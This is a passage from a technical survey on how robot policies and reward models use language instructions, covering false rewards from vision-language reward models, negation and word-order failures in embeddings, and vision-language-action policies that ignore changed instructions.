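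Zhang and colleagues trained agents with Reward-Zero added to an existing hand-written reward. A four-legged robot learned to reach a target faster and more reliably than with the hand-written reward alone. Because the hand-written reward still measured the real task, this is much weaker evidence for CLIP as a reward than the humanoid experiments.

### Would larger models solve the problem?

The humanoid experiments suggest that larger encoders make better rewards, while the altered recordings suggest that similarity scores are inherently prone to false positives. Together, they provide little evidence on whether larger encoders reduce false positives, because the humanoid study gave the agent few ways to earn a false reward, and *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, which tested many kinds of false reward, did not compare encoders of increasing size.

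Some errors don't depend on the encoder's size or quality. For example, a single image can't show whether a robot turned off a machine before or after repairing it. Other errors, such as confusing crossed arms with ordinary standing, may well disappear with a better encoder.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges of 2,831 robot recordings. The models take the video and the instruction together and rate progress from 1 to 5. None did well on every kind of task. Two models that the researchers trained for this purpose, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. To create failures for training, the researchers paired videos of successful attempts with instructions that the robot hadn't followed, or cut the videos short.

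Lee and colleagues also found that robots performed better when trained with more accurate reward models, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. Robots learned faster from progress ratings than from a learned yes-or-no reward, whereas BIMI's yes-or-no reward had improved on a continuous one. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues started with policies that had already learned from demonstrations and rated each attempt only once, at the end. Their agents therefore had less need to explore and fewer chances to collect partial rewards during an attempt.

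### When success and mistakes rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues showed in *CriticHack* (October 2026) that an accurate reward model can still teach a robot the wrong behaviour. They told a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers and trained it with Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the simulator checked for success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. Training with the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model caused the same problem.

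Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. It achieved very little in most of the rest. Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures almost as highly as successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Its average over all attempts was 0.32, and it looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original policy. The best policy under those conditions multiplies the original probability of each attempt by

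exp(R / β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training. To see the effect, suppose every attempt received the average score for its type, which works out at 0.18 for the other failures. With a β of 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Success scores higher than opening the wrong drawer, but both become more common because both score above the average.

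On a real robot arm, the policies trained with Robometer in simulation failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training. The success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so tracking only successes would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

Robometer outputs a probability of success rather than a cosine similarity, but it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer when the instruction named the upper one. It seems to have responded to the opening of a drawer without using the word that specified which one. Replacing cosine similarity therefore does not by itself prevent such errors. Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, a reward based on the similarity between the final image and the instruction. In a more limited kind of training, wrong-object failures became more common in 11 of 20 runs, including runs with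 Robometer and runs with LIV.

Larger encoders can therefore make visible differences easier to detect, as they did for kneeling, but the remaining errors matter most when they favour something the agent can easily do. The same reward model can be safe in one arrangement of objects and harmful in another. In a stacking task with a red cube and a similar decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with whichever cube started in one of the two positions. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% when the decoy started there, and lowered it from 18% to zero when the two cubes were swapped.

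Luo and colleagues found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the images again and scores the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no extra reward, because the drawer appears closed in the new images. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and failed by opening the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

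They also propose a check before training. People or a simulator label a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, and the reward model scores them. For the drawers, a warning sign is that wrong-object failures score above the average attempt. For the cubes, where stacking one replaces stacking the other, those failures are compared with correct stacks instead. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, but it can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

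## Negation, word order and other content that similarity scores miss, 2018 to 2026

Robots learning to open the middle drawer also learned to open the wrong one because their reward model made little use of the word "middle". The cause of such an error is hard to find in a working robot because the encoder, the comparison of embeddings and the policy can all contribute. Researchers have therefore also tested encoders alone, using pairs of sentences or sentences paired with photos.

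The instruction "put the red mug, not the blue one, on the tray before you open the drawer" contains object names, colours, a negation, a spatial relation, an order of actions and a number (one mug). Of these, encoders preserve object names best. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP short texts that each named one object. CLIP scored a photo containing the object higher than one without it 88% of the time.

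### Winoground, ARO and NegBench

"The mug is on the tray" and "the tray is on the mug" contain the same words. In 2022, Thrush and others published Winoground, a benchmark of 400 items built on pairs like this. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, explains how it works. Each item has two captions and two photos, one for each caption, and a model scores all four combinations. It passes the text test if each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. It passes the image test if each caption scores higher with its own photo, and the group test if it passes both of these. In March 2026, Bhattacharya reported these pass rates:

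| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.8% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| BLIP | 48.5% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.3% | 36.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 74.5% | 72.0% | 62.8% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often. They would pass the group test, which requires passing both, one time in six, or about 17%, because the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four scores. Bhattacharya puts chance on the group test at 6.3%, which is 25% of 25%, but this wrongly treats the two tests as independent. CLIP therefore does worse than guessing on the group test, probably because the two captions have almost the same vector, so the photo closer to one caption is usually closer to the other.

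BLIP and LLaVA process the caption and the photo together, unlike CLIP. Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images, did far better than BLIP or LLaVA. Bhattacharya describes Qwen3-VL's score as a cosine in one place and as the probability of the answer "yes" in another, so the result is weak evidence about cosine similarity.

Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in each caption, which lowered Qwen3-VL's group score from 62.8% to 43.0%. If every swap had turned a caption into its partner, a model that got all the roles right would have dropped to zero. Not all Winoground pairs differ in this way, but the drop suggests that Qwen3-VL uses roles to some extent. CLIP's score fell only from 9.0% to 7.5%.

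Bhattacharya reports that Wu and others (2025) got higher scores by matching both captions with both photos at once and adding some self-training at test time. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, reached 67%, and GPT-4.1 reached 91.4%, above the human score. Guessing would give 50%, because two captions can pair up with two photos in only two ways, so SigLIP's 67% is modest. But it suggests that the model's vectors contain some information about roles that the standard test misses.

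The ARO benchmark (2023), by Yuksekgonul and others, tests attributes, relations and word order with more than 50,000 cases. It showed that models like CLIP treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words. BLIP, for example, chose "the grass is eating the horse" over the correct caption with 81% confidence. But many of ARO's wrong captions are odd enough to reject without looking at the photo. Hsieh and others therefore created SugarCrepe, whose wrong captions are fluent enough that a text-only model does about as well as chance.

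NegBench (2025), by Alhamoud and others, tests how well models handle negation. In one part, models choose the right caption from four, so guessing gives 25%. In tests by Alshehri and colleagues, CLIP scored 39.3% on this task with photos from COCO, a large collection of captioned pictures. SigLIP 2 is newer and much better at ordinary image search, but it scored 27.2%.

In the mug instruction, as in SHIFTT's putting task, a robot hardly needs word order to tell which object to move and where to put it, but it does need word order for "put the red cube on the blue cube".

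### Why "do" and "do not" get similar vectors

Word2vec gives opposite words similar vectors, and sentence embeddings do much the same with a sentence and its negation. The words that fit "put the mug on the ___" also fit "do not put the mug on the ___", so "not" makes little difference when BERT learns to fill the gap. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, add that a sentence and its negation appear in similar contexts.

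Averaging word vectors makes similarity scores even less sensitive to negation. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The average for "put red mug on tray" then has a cosine of 5/√(5 × 7), or about 0.85, with the average for "do not put red mug on tray". With "put red mug on table", the cosine is 4/5, or 0.80. The sentence that forbids the action is therefore closer to the instruction than the one that changes the destination. BERT's context-dependent vectors can avoid this, but only if training rewards the encoder for letting "not" change the vectors of the other words.

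Captions seldom contain negation, because people mostly describe what a picture shows. Only 2.5% of the COCO captions that Alshehri and colleagues parsed contained a negation or an explicit "and" or "or" between concepts. CLIP was trained on other captions, which are likely to be similar in this respect.

The effect persists in encoders further trained on sentence pairs. Truong and colleagues tested an MPNet model fine-tuned on a billion such pairs. "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

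### Fine-tuning on negated sentences

Truong and colleagues tried to correct this with contrastive training. They started with 50,000 sentences and had GPT-3.5 negate each one in four ways:

- with the verb, as in "is not flying"
- with a word such as "no" or "never"
- with a prefix or suffix, as in "non-flying"
- with a word of opposite meaning, as in "grounded" for "flying".

GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions, with phrases such as "reportedly" or "it's not entirely clear". Removing versions that changed too much of the wording left about 31,000 sentences and 248,000 training triples. For each triple, training moved the original sentence's embedding closer to that of a hedged version and further from that of a negated one.

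| Test | Guessing | MPNet | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (negation in search) | 25% | 8.1% | 40.6% |
| ExcluIR (queries with exclusions) | 50% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| General retrieval | – | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | – | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. MPNet scores 8.1%, which is below chance, probably for the same reason as CLIP's result on Winoground. The two queries have nearly the same vector, so the same document ranks first for both.

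Fine-tuning makes negation much easier to detect from cosine similarity, but the encoder still fails on most NevIR items and becomes less accurate in ordinary search. Training on more triples raised the negation scores further but lowered the general scores. Truong and colleagues found the best balance at about 150,000 triples.

The hedged sentences could also cause trouble if a robot used this encoder for rewards, because training treats "the mug is probably on the tray" as a match for "the mug is on the tray". A captioner's guess could then produce almost as much reward as a definite report. For the "global warming" sentences, the fine-tuned encoder still gave a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the claim that there wasn't enough evidence.

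### Adding "not" or "the"

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, proposed a test called Concept Separation Curves, which needs no labelled data. It makes up to three copies of a sentence with an extra article, such as "the", and up to three with an extra "not". It then computes the cosine similarity between each copy and the original, and draws a curve of the scores for each group. Adding "not" should lower the similarity more than adding "the", because only "not" changes the meaning much. The result is the overlap between the two curves, which ranges from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical).

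GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, had an overlap of 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of skills, such as "giving orders". The overlap was 0.29 on longer Dutch web texts, because a single added word matters less in a long sentence. LaBSE, which covers many languages, ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 across the datasets. MPNet had an overlap of at least 0.95 on all of them, so its cosines hardly distinguished an added "not" from an added article.

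The program inserts "not" or an article at a random position, which can produce "put the not mug on the tray" or "put the the mug on the tray", so a low cosine may partly reflect bad grammar. The overlap also doesn't show which curve is higher, and with FastText the copies with "not" were closer to the original than the copies with an article.

MPNet's scores also had a second peak near −1, which would mean that adding one word had nearly reversed the vector's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this peak to sensitivity to word position. But the peak is hard to reconcile with the cosines of 0.72 to 0.81 that Truong and colleagues found between quite differently worded sentences, so a technical problem may have affected the MPNet results.

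### How far "not" moves the vector

Alshehri and colleagues distinguished the information in CLIP's text vectors from the information that cosine similarity uses. They ranked photos by their similarity to "a dog" and again by their similarity to "no dog", and did the same for other objects. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For texts such as "no dog", a photo without the object scored higher than one with it only 11% of the time.

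They then subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The difference had an average length of 0.31, compared with 1 for each full vector. Its direction was fairly consistent, since the differences for two objects had an average cosine of 0.62. CLIP therefore encodes negation, but "dog" and "not dog" are still very similar, because two vectors of length 1 that lie 0.31 apart have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

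The difference vector carries useful information. When the researchers ranked photos by this vector alone, a photo without the object scored higher 70% of the time. To find out why the full vector did so much worse, they split each text vector t into two parts:

t = t_span + t_rest

For "not a dog", t_span is the part in the direction of "a dog", and t_rest is the part at right angles to it. If v is the image vector, the similarity score is

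v · t = v · t_span + v · t_rest

The first term rises when the photo contains a dog, and it usually determines the ranking because it varies much more from photo to photo than the second. Multiplying t_rest by increasingly large numbers raised the share of correct comparisons from 12% to about 66%. The ordinary cosine obscures this information, but even a better reading of the vector recovers only a weak signal.

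"Neither a cat nor a dog" fails for a different reason. A photo with neither animal scores higher on t_rest than a wrong photo only 17% of the time, so amplifying t_rest can't help. Rewording the text as "not a cat and not a dog" made almost no difference. This part of the vector seems to reflect how prominent the named objects are in the photo.

When a text names two objects, CLIP's score is close to the average of its scores for each object alone, whether the text contains "and", "or" or "neither". Changing "and" to "or" affected the ranking about as little as a trivial rewording did. For "neither A nor B", photos with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair of objects.

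Fine-tuning on difficult or negated captions did not correct how CLIP ranks photos for "no X". Alshehri and colleagues tested five versions that other researchers had fine-tuned this way, and these scored photos without the object higher than photos with it only 9% to 19% of the time.

### Applying "not" outside the encoder

Their own method, called factored scoring, leaves the encoder unchanged and handles the logic separately. A language model first splits the text into concepts and marks the negated ones. CLIP then compares the photo with each concept, and the program converts each cosine s into a probability that the concept is present:

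p = σ(30(s − 0.22))

Here σ is the function from word2vec's training that turns any number into a probability. The values 30 and 0.22 come from a separate set of photos. For a negated concept, the program replaces p with 1 − p. When several conditions must all hold, it combines their probabilities with the harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low.

The program then adjusts the original similarity:

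corrected similarity = original + (logit(p_logic) − logit(p_mean)) / 30

where p_logic is the combined probability, p_mean is the plain average of the probabilities before any negation, and logit is the inverse of σ. Without "and", "or" or a negation, the correction is zero, so ordinary searches work as before.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a camera sees only the tray and the goal is "a red mug and no blue mug". The cosine is 0.26 for a mug that is on the tray and 0.18 for one that isn't, and the original similarity is the average of the two cosines.

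| On the tray | Original similarity | Combined probability | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug only | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Blue mug only | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Both mugs | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The original similarity is highest when both mugs are on the tray and doesn't distinguish between the other two cases. The correction ranks the right arrangement first.

Alshehri and colleagues tested the method on NegBench and on their own FACTOR-Bench, where a model chooses between two captions for a photo. The captions may differ only in their logic, as in "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle".

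| Method | FACTOR-Bench | NegBench (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| CLIP | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Best fine-tuned CLIP on each test | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| CLIP, factored | 85.5% | 60.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 65.0% | 27.2% |
| SigLIP 2, factored | 90.7% | 65.2% |

SigLIP 2's score on NegBench more than doubled with its weights unchanged, which is strong evidence that the comparison caused many of its errors. The method still depends on the encoder recognising the objects. With CLIP, it scored 90.4% on items whose objects the encoder detected reliably and 76.0% on items with an object the encoder detected poorly.

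The instruction "not the blue one" allows the blue mug to stay in view, as long as the robot doesn't put it on the tray. Kang and Lin (2026) make a similar distinction in *NEGATE*, a method for generating videos, between an absent object and an unused one, as in "a person holding a phone but not using it". A program that checks a picture of the whole kitchen for "no blue mug" would reject a correct result. It would have to check only the tray or score "a blue mug on the tray", and the second option again relies on the encoder to represent the relation between the mug and the tray.

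### Phrases as sums of their parts

Colour words raise another problem, since the vector must show which object each colour describes. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the sum of two word vectors approximates the vector for their compound, using 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore" and encoders from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the compound's vector was 0.77. The best formula they tried, a linear one fitted to the data, reached 0.87.

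Addition worked about as well for invented compounds such as "zoodough", which are unlikely to have appeared in the encoders' training data. It also worked for colours combined with nouns. With the Google and Mistral encoders, the sum of the embeddings for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the embedding for "red ball" as the embedding for "red-colored ball" was.

This helps a robot handle an unfamiliar combination of colour and object. But like averaging, pure addition gives "a red mug on a blue tray" and "a blue mug on a red tray" the same vector. The encoders aren't purely additive, and Nagar and colleagues did not test phrases with two colours. Their results show that the vector for "red mug" clearly reflects both words, but not that a longer sentence's vector records which colour belongs to which object.

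Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with whole sentences in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 requests such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?", which has the labels location, theatre name and genre. They averaged the vectors of requests with the same labels. Then they left out one combination of labels at a time, estimated a vector for each label from the rest, and added the label vectors to predict the vector for the missing combination.

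For Sentence-BERT, the prediction had an average cosine of 0.78 with the real vector, compared with 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The right vector was among the five closest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. So a good deal of a sentence vector comes from a sum of its topics. But with a cosine of 0.78, about 40% of the real vector's squared length lies outside the predicted direction. Some of this could come from word order or roles, but it could equally come from details the labels don't cover.

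### "Before", and how many mugs

FACTOR-Bench covers "and", "or" and "not", but not "before". If CLIP averages actions as it does objects, it will place "put the mug on the tray before you open the drawer" close to the same sentence with the actions reversed. The results for altered recordings in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* are consistent with this, since pairs with the wrong order still received high scores.

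Word order affects the vectors, but not always in ways that reflect meaning. Alshehri and colleagues compared texts that should score the same, such as "A and B" and "B and A". CLIP's scores differed by more than 0.001 for 90% of such pairs. A policy might still learn to infer the order of actions from these small differences. A planner can avoid the problem by giving the robot the two actions one at a time.

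Similarity scores may also miss number. "The red mug" implies exactly one, but a photo of two red mugs contains at least as much evidence for "red mug" as a photo of one. Guo and colleagues did not test numbers, though they point out that people know ten pelps are more than two without knowing what a pelp is. Alshehri and colleagues leave open whether factored scoring can handle counting, relations between objects, or which attribute belongs to which object. Their parser correctly treats "no fewer than 3 dogs" as a positive description, but the encoder still has to recognise that there are three.

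### Would longer vectors help?

One possible explanation for all these failures is that a few hundred numbers can't hold everything in a sentence. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this general kind. Suppose a search system stores n documents as vectors of length 1, and every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query. Each document in the set must score higher than every other document by at least 2γ. The number of entries d in each vector must then satisfy

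d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof starts with two queries whose answers are different sets. At least one document belongs only to the first set and at least one only to the second. The queries must rank these two documents in opposite orders, each time with a gap of at least 2γ, which is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap. They must all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

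For a gap of 0.2, each vector must have at least 425 numbers to make it possible to retrieve any set of 100 documents from a million. Retrieving any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296, which is more than many systems use. Real encoders need more than the minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, although the formula gives a minimum of 4.

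A robot choosing one action usually has an easier task. The VirtualHome household simulator has 47,522 possible steps. By the same formula, a vector needs at least 5 numbers to pick out any single step and at least 9 to pick out any pair. Even several times that many would fit easily in a 512-number vector, so the limit probably doesn't explain why CLIP mishandles "not the blue one". It matters more for requests that can pick out almost any combination from a large collection, such as all the objects that meet several unrelated conditions. Weller and colleagues suggest handling these requests with several vectors per text or with a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together.

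### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence leaves out some of what the speaker wants. The mug instruction doesn't specify whether to empty the mug first or how far to open the drawer. If the blue mug is already on the tray, it isn't clear whether the robot should remove it. If there are two red mugs, "the red mug" could mean either one.

A frozen encoder that receives only the sentence gives it the same vector in every kitchen and for every speaker, so however accurate it is, it can't resolve questions that depend on the scene or the speaker. The agent has to get the answers from the scene, from earlier experience with the speaker, or by asking a question such as "Which red mug?"

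Röder (2026), in *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, distinguishes three sources of misunderstanding. An instruction can be ambiguous because it leaves something out, the speaker can say something they didn't intend, or the speaker and the robot can lack shared background knowledge. Röder trained simulated agents to change course when the operator adds a correction, which requires them to reinterpret the original goal in light of the new words and what has happened so far. Agents learned this better when the system also generated suitable corrections after the fact from what they had done. A correction helps after a mistake has become visible, whereas a question from the agent could prevent the mistake.

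People and machines can also divide up the world differently. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of somebody standing in a bike lane, probably because they don't distinguish it from the pavement. An observer who assumes that they know about the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

Rane and colleagues studied this in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a person's actions to infer what reward they are pursuing. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows all the routes will infer that she prefers fast food.

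They derived an upper limit on how much worse a program can do if it ignores such differences:

γR_max / (1 − γ)² × D

R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less, and D measures how much the person's picture of the world differs from the real one. The loss is at most 90 × R_max × D when γ is 0.9, and at most 9,900 × R_max × D when γ is 0.99. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a small difference in concepts can lead to a large loss when rewards far in the future matter.

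In simulated mazes, some walkers didn't notice gaps in the obstacles and ended up at their second choice in two mazes out of three. A program that inferred only their preferences confidently picked the wrong goal, while a program that also considered whether they had noticed the gaps picked the right one. When 100 people did the same task, their judgements were much closer to the second program's.

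Rane and colleagues studied behaviour rather than instructions, but the same difficulty can arise with an instruction to put the red mug on the tray. The speaker may call any cup with a handle a mug, while the robot's training data may separate mugs from teacups. If the only red cup on the table is a teacup, the robot could interpret every word as its training data suggests and still find no red mug.

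## Language models built into robot policies, 2023 to 2026

A policy may fail to use an instruction even when the instruction is clear and the encoder represents every word of it. Since RT-2 in 2023, researchers have increasingly built robot policies around large pre-trained models that supply a vector for every word instead of one for the whole sentence. The best of these policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts on common tests. But when researchers kept a familiar scene and asked for a different object, four of these policies nearly always reached for the original object.

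### From one vector to every word

BC-Z and RT-1 received the instruction as a single vector z, which can blur which word belongs with which. A vision-language-action model (VLA) keeps the vectors separate, so the policy becomes

π(a | o, h₁, …, h_n)

where o is the camera image and h₁ to h_n are the vectors of the word pieces. The part of the network that produces the movements reads these vectors through attention. It can give "mug" a large weight while the arm reaches for the mug, and "tray" a large weight later. As in one version of the SHIFTT agent, attention can also connect words with parts of the image. Training determines all these weights, and it favours large weights on the words only if they help the policy match the demonstrations.

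π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a pre-trained vision-language model to a second network called an action expert, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, explain. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a short sequence of movements. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, treat PaliGemma, a model that accepts images and text, as the starting point for π0.5's vision-language part. This part doesn't work like BC-Z's frozen encoder, because its instruction vectors change considerably when researchers fine-tune the policy on robot tasks.

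GR00T N1.7 has a similar design. NVIDIA (2026) built it around Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction and passes its output to a 32-layer action network. The policy uses only 16 of Cosmos-Reason2-2B's 28 text layers, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*. In a walkthrough on adapting the policy to new tasks, NVIDIA keeps the language model frozen. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) lists T5 as the text encoder but also describes the same Cosmos backbone, which seems inconsistent.

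| Policy | Instruction encoder | Frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Vision-language model based on PaliGemma | Apparently not |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Yes, in NVIDIA's walkthrough |
| LingBot-VA | T5, trained on text | Yes |
| FastWAM | T5, trained on text | Not specified |

### Policies that also predict video

LingBot-VA and FastWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. Both grew out of Wan2.2-5B, a model that generates video from text. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the usual approach as

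p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv

where l is the instruction and v is the future video. The model imagines what the camera will see if the task goes well, then works out which movements would lead there. The integral averages over the possible videos.

*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA, in which a frozen T5 encoder turns the instruction into word vectors that the network processes through attention. The model predicts a few video frames, selects movements to match them and then replaces the predicted frames with what the camera recorded. It doesn't finish generating each frame, because a blurry version is enough for selecting the movements.

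FastWAM learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it controls a robot. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, it succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% for a version that generated the video first. Without video training, the success rate was 83.8%. Skipping the video also cut computing time per decision from 810 to 190 milliseconds. However, *iWAM* (2026) later found that FastWAM did much worse than the video-first version on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar environments.

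Video prediction could in principle make a policy depend more on its instruction, because a video of the robot lifting the milk looks different from a video of it lifting the ketchup. But if the training videos from a scene always show the robot lifting the ketchup, the video model can learn to ignore the instruction too.

### When the scene gives away the task

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a policy without any instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from a benchmark called RoboCasa, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks:

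| LIBERO set | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, nearly every scene comes with a single task, so the camera image is enough to identify it. In Goal, the tasks share a scene. With a bowl, a stove and a drawer in view, the instruction could be "put the bowl on the stove" or "put the bowl in the drawer". The score of 9.8% is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random and doing it well.

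The pattern comes from how people collect robot data. An operator sets up a scene and repeats one task many times, because changing the task usually means rearranging the objects. Lian and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show the effect on training:

π(a | o, l) = p(l | a, o) p(a | o) / p(l | o)

Suppose every recording from one kitchen has the instruction "put the mug on the tray". The image then determines the instruction, so p(l | o) is 1. Seeing the robot's movements can't make the instruction more certain, so p(l | a, o) is also 1. Therefore π(a | o, l) = p(a | o), which means the policy depends on the image alone. Training on these demonstrations doesn't favor a policy that uses the instruction over one that ignores it, because both can match them perfectly.

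Guo and colleagues measure how much a dataset leaves for the instruction to decide. If K_s tasks share scene s, there are K tasks in all, and each has equally many demonstrations, the average uncertainty about the task after seeing the scene is

H = Σ (K_s / K) log₂ K_s

For LIBERO, this is 0.88 bits, less than the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The ten Goal tasks share one scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. The other 30 tasks contribute only about 0.05 bits.

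These comparisons show that a policy can complete much of LIBERO without instructions, but a policy trained with instructions may still have learned to use both the scene and the words. Testing whether it ignores the instruction requires changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instructions for the LIBERO-Object tasks. Each of the ten scenes contains six objects besides the basket, and its original instruction always asks for the same one, as in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The researchers replaced "ketchup" with the name of another object in the scene, such as "milk". Every replacement object was visible and within reach, and the policies had seen all the objects in training. An attempt counted towards an object if the robot clearly approached it or tried to handle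 it.

| Setting and policy | Went for new target | Completed new task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation: GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation: FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation: LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot: π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
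| Real robot: GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Picking one of the six objects at random would yield the new target about 17% of the time, so all four policies did worse than chance. Poor motor control can't explain this, because the policies usually put the wrong object in the basket.

The new word disrupted π0.5's movements more often than it redirected them toward the new object. With the original instruction, the policy completed the old task in 98.2% of attempts. With the changed instruction, it completed the old task in 69.5% of attempts and went for the new object in only 13.0%.

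LingBot-VA's result is especially informative because its text encoder is frozen, so robot training can't have erased the encoder's distinction between "milk" and "ketchup". That information must have gone unused in the later layers, which combine the words with the image and determine the movements.

### Random nouns and random sentences

In a second test, Jiang and colleagues used instructions that made no sense for the scene. They replaced either the object names with random nouns or the whole instruction with a sentence from a template that can produce sentences like "The pizza fell off the volcano and landed on the sock." They still counted completing the original task as success.

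| Tasks and instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Object: random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Object: random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| Goal: original | 98.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Goal: random nouns | 81.5% | 75.2% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| Goal: random sentence | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

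Given a random sentence, FastWAM still put the right object in the basket 87% of the time, and the other policies did so in about half to two-thirds of attempts. The drop from the original scores shows that the words affect these policies, but not that the policies respond to their meaning. A random sentence produces vectors unlike any in the robot's training, which could disrupt its movements as a strange camera image might.

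The same policies depend heavily on the instruction in the Goal tasks, where they can't infer the task from the scene, so their architecture allows them to use language. They seem to use it in a scene only when the training data for that scene required it.

Jiang and colleagues used the network's final layer to convert the vectors in its intermediate layers into movements, to see where in the network the words have an effect. They compared these movements with those produced by the original instruction. Random sentences generally changed the movements most, followed by the names of other objects in the scene and then by the names of absent objects. The analysis covers one successful attempt per policy. It measures how far the predicted movements shifted, but not whether they shifted towards the newly requested object.

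### What the probes recover

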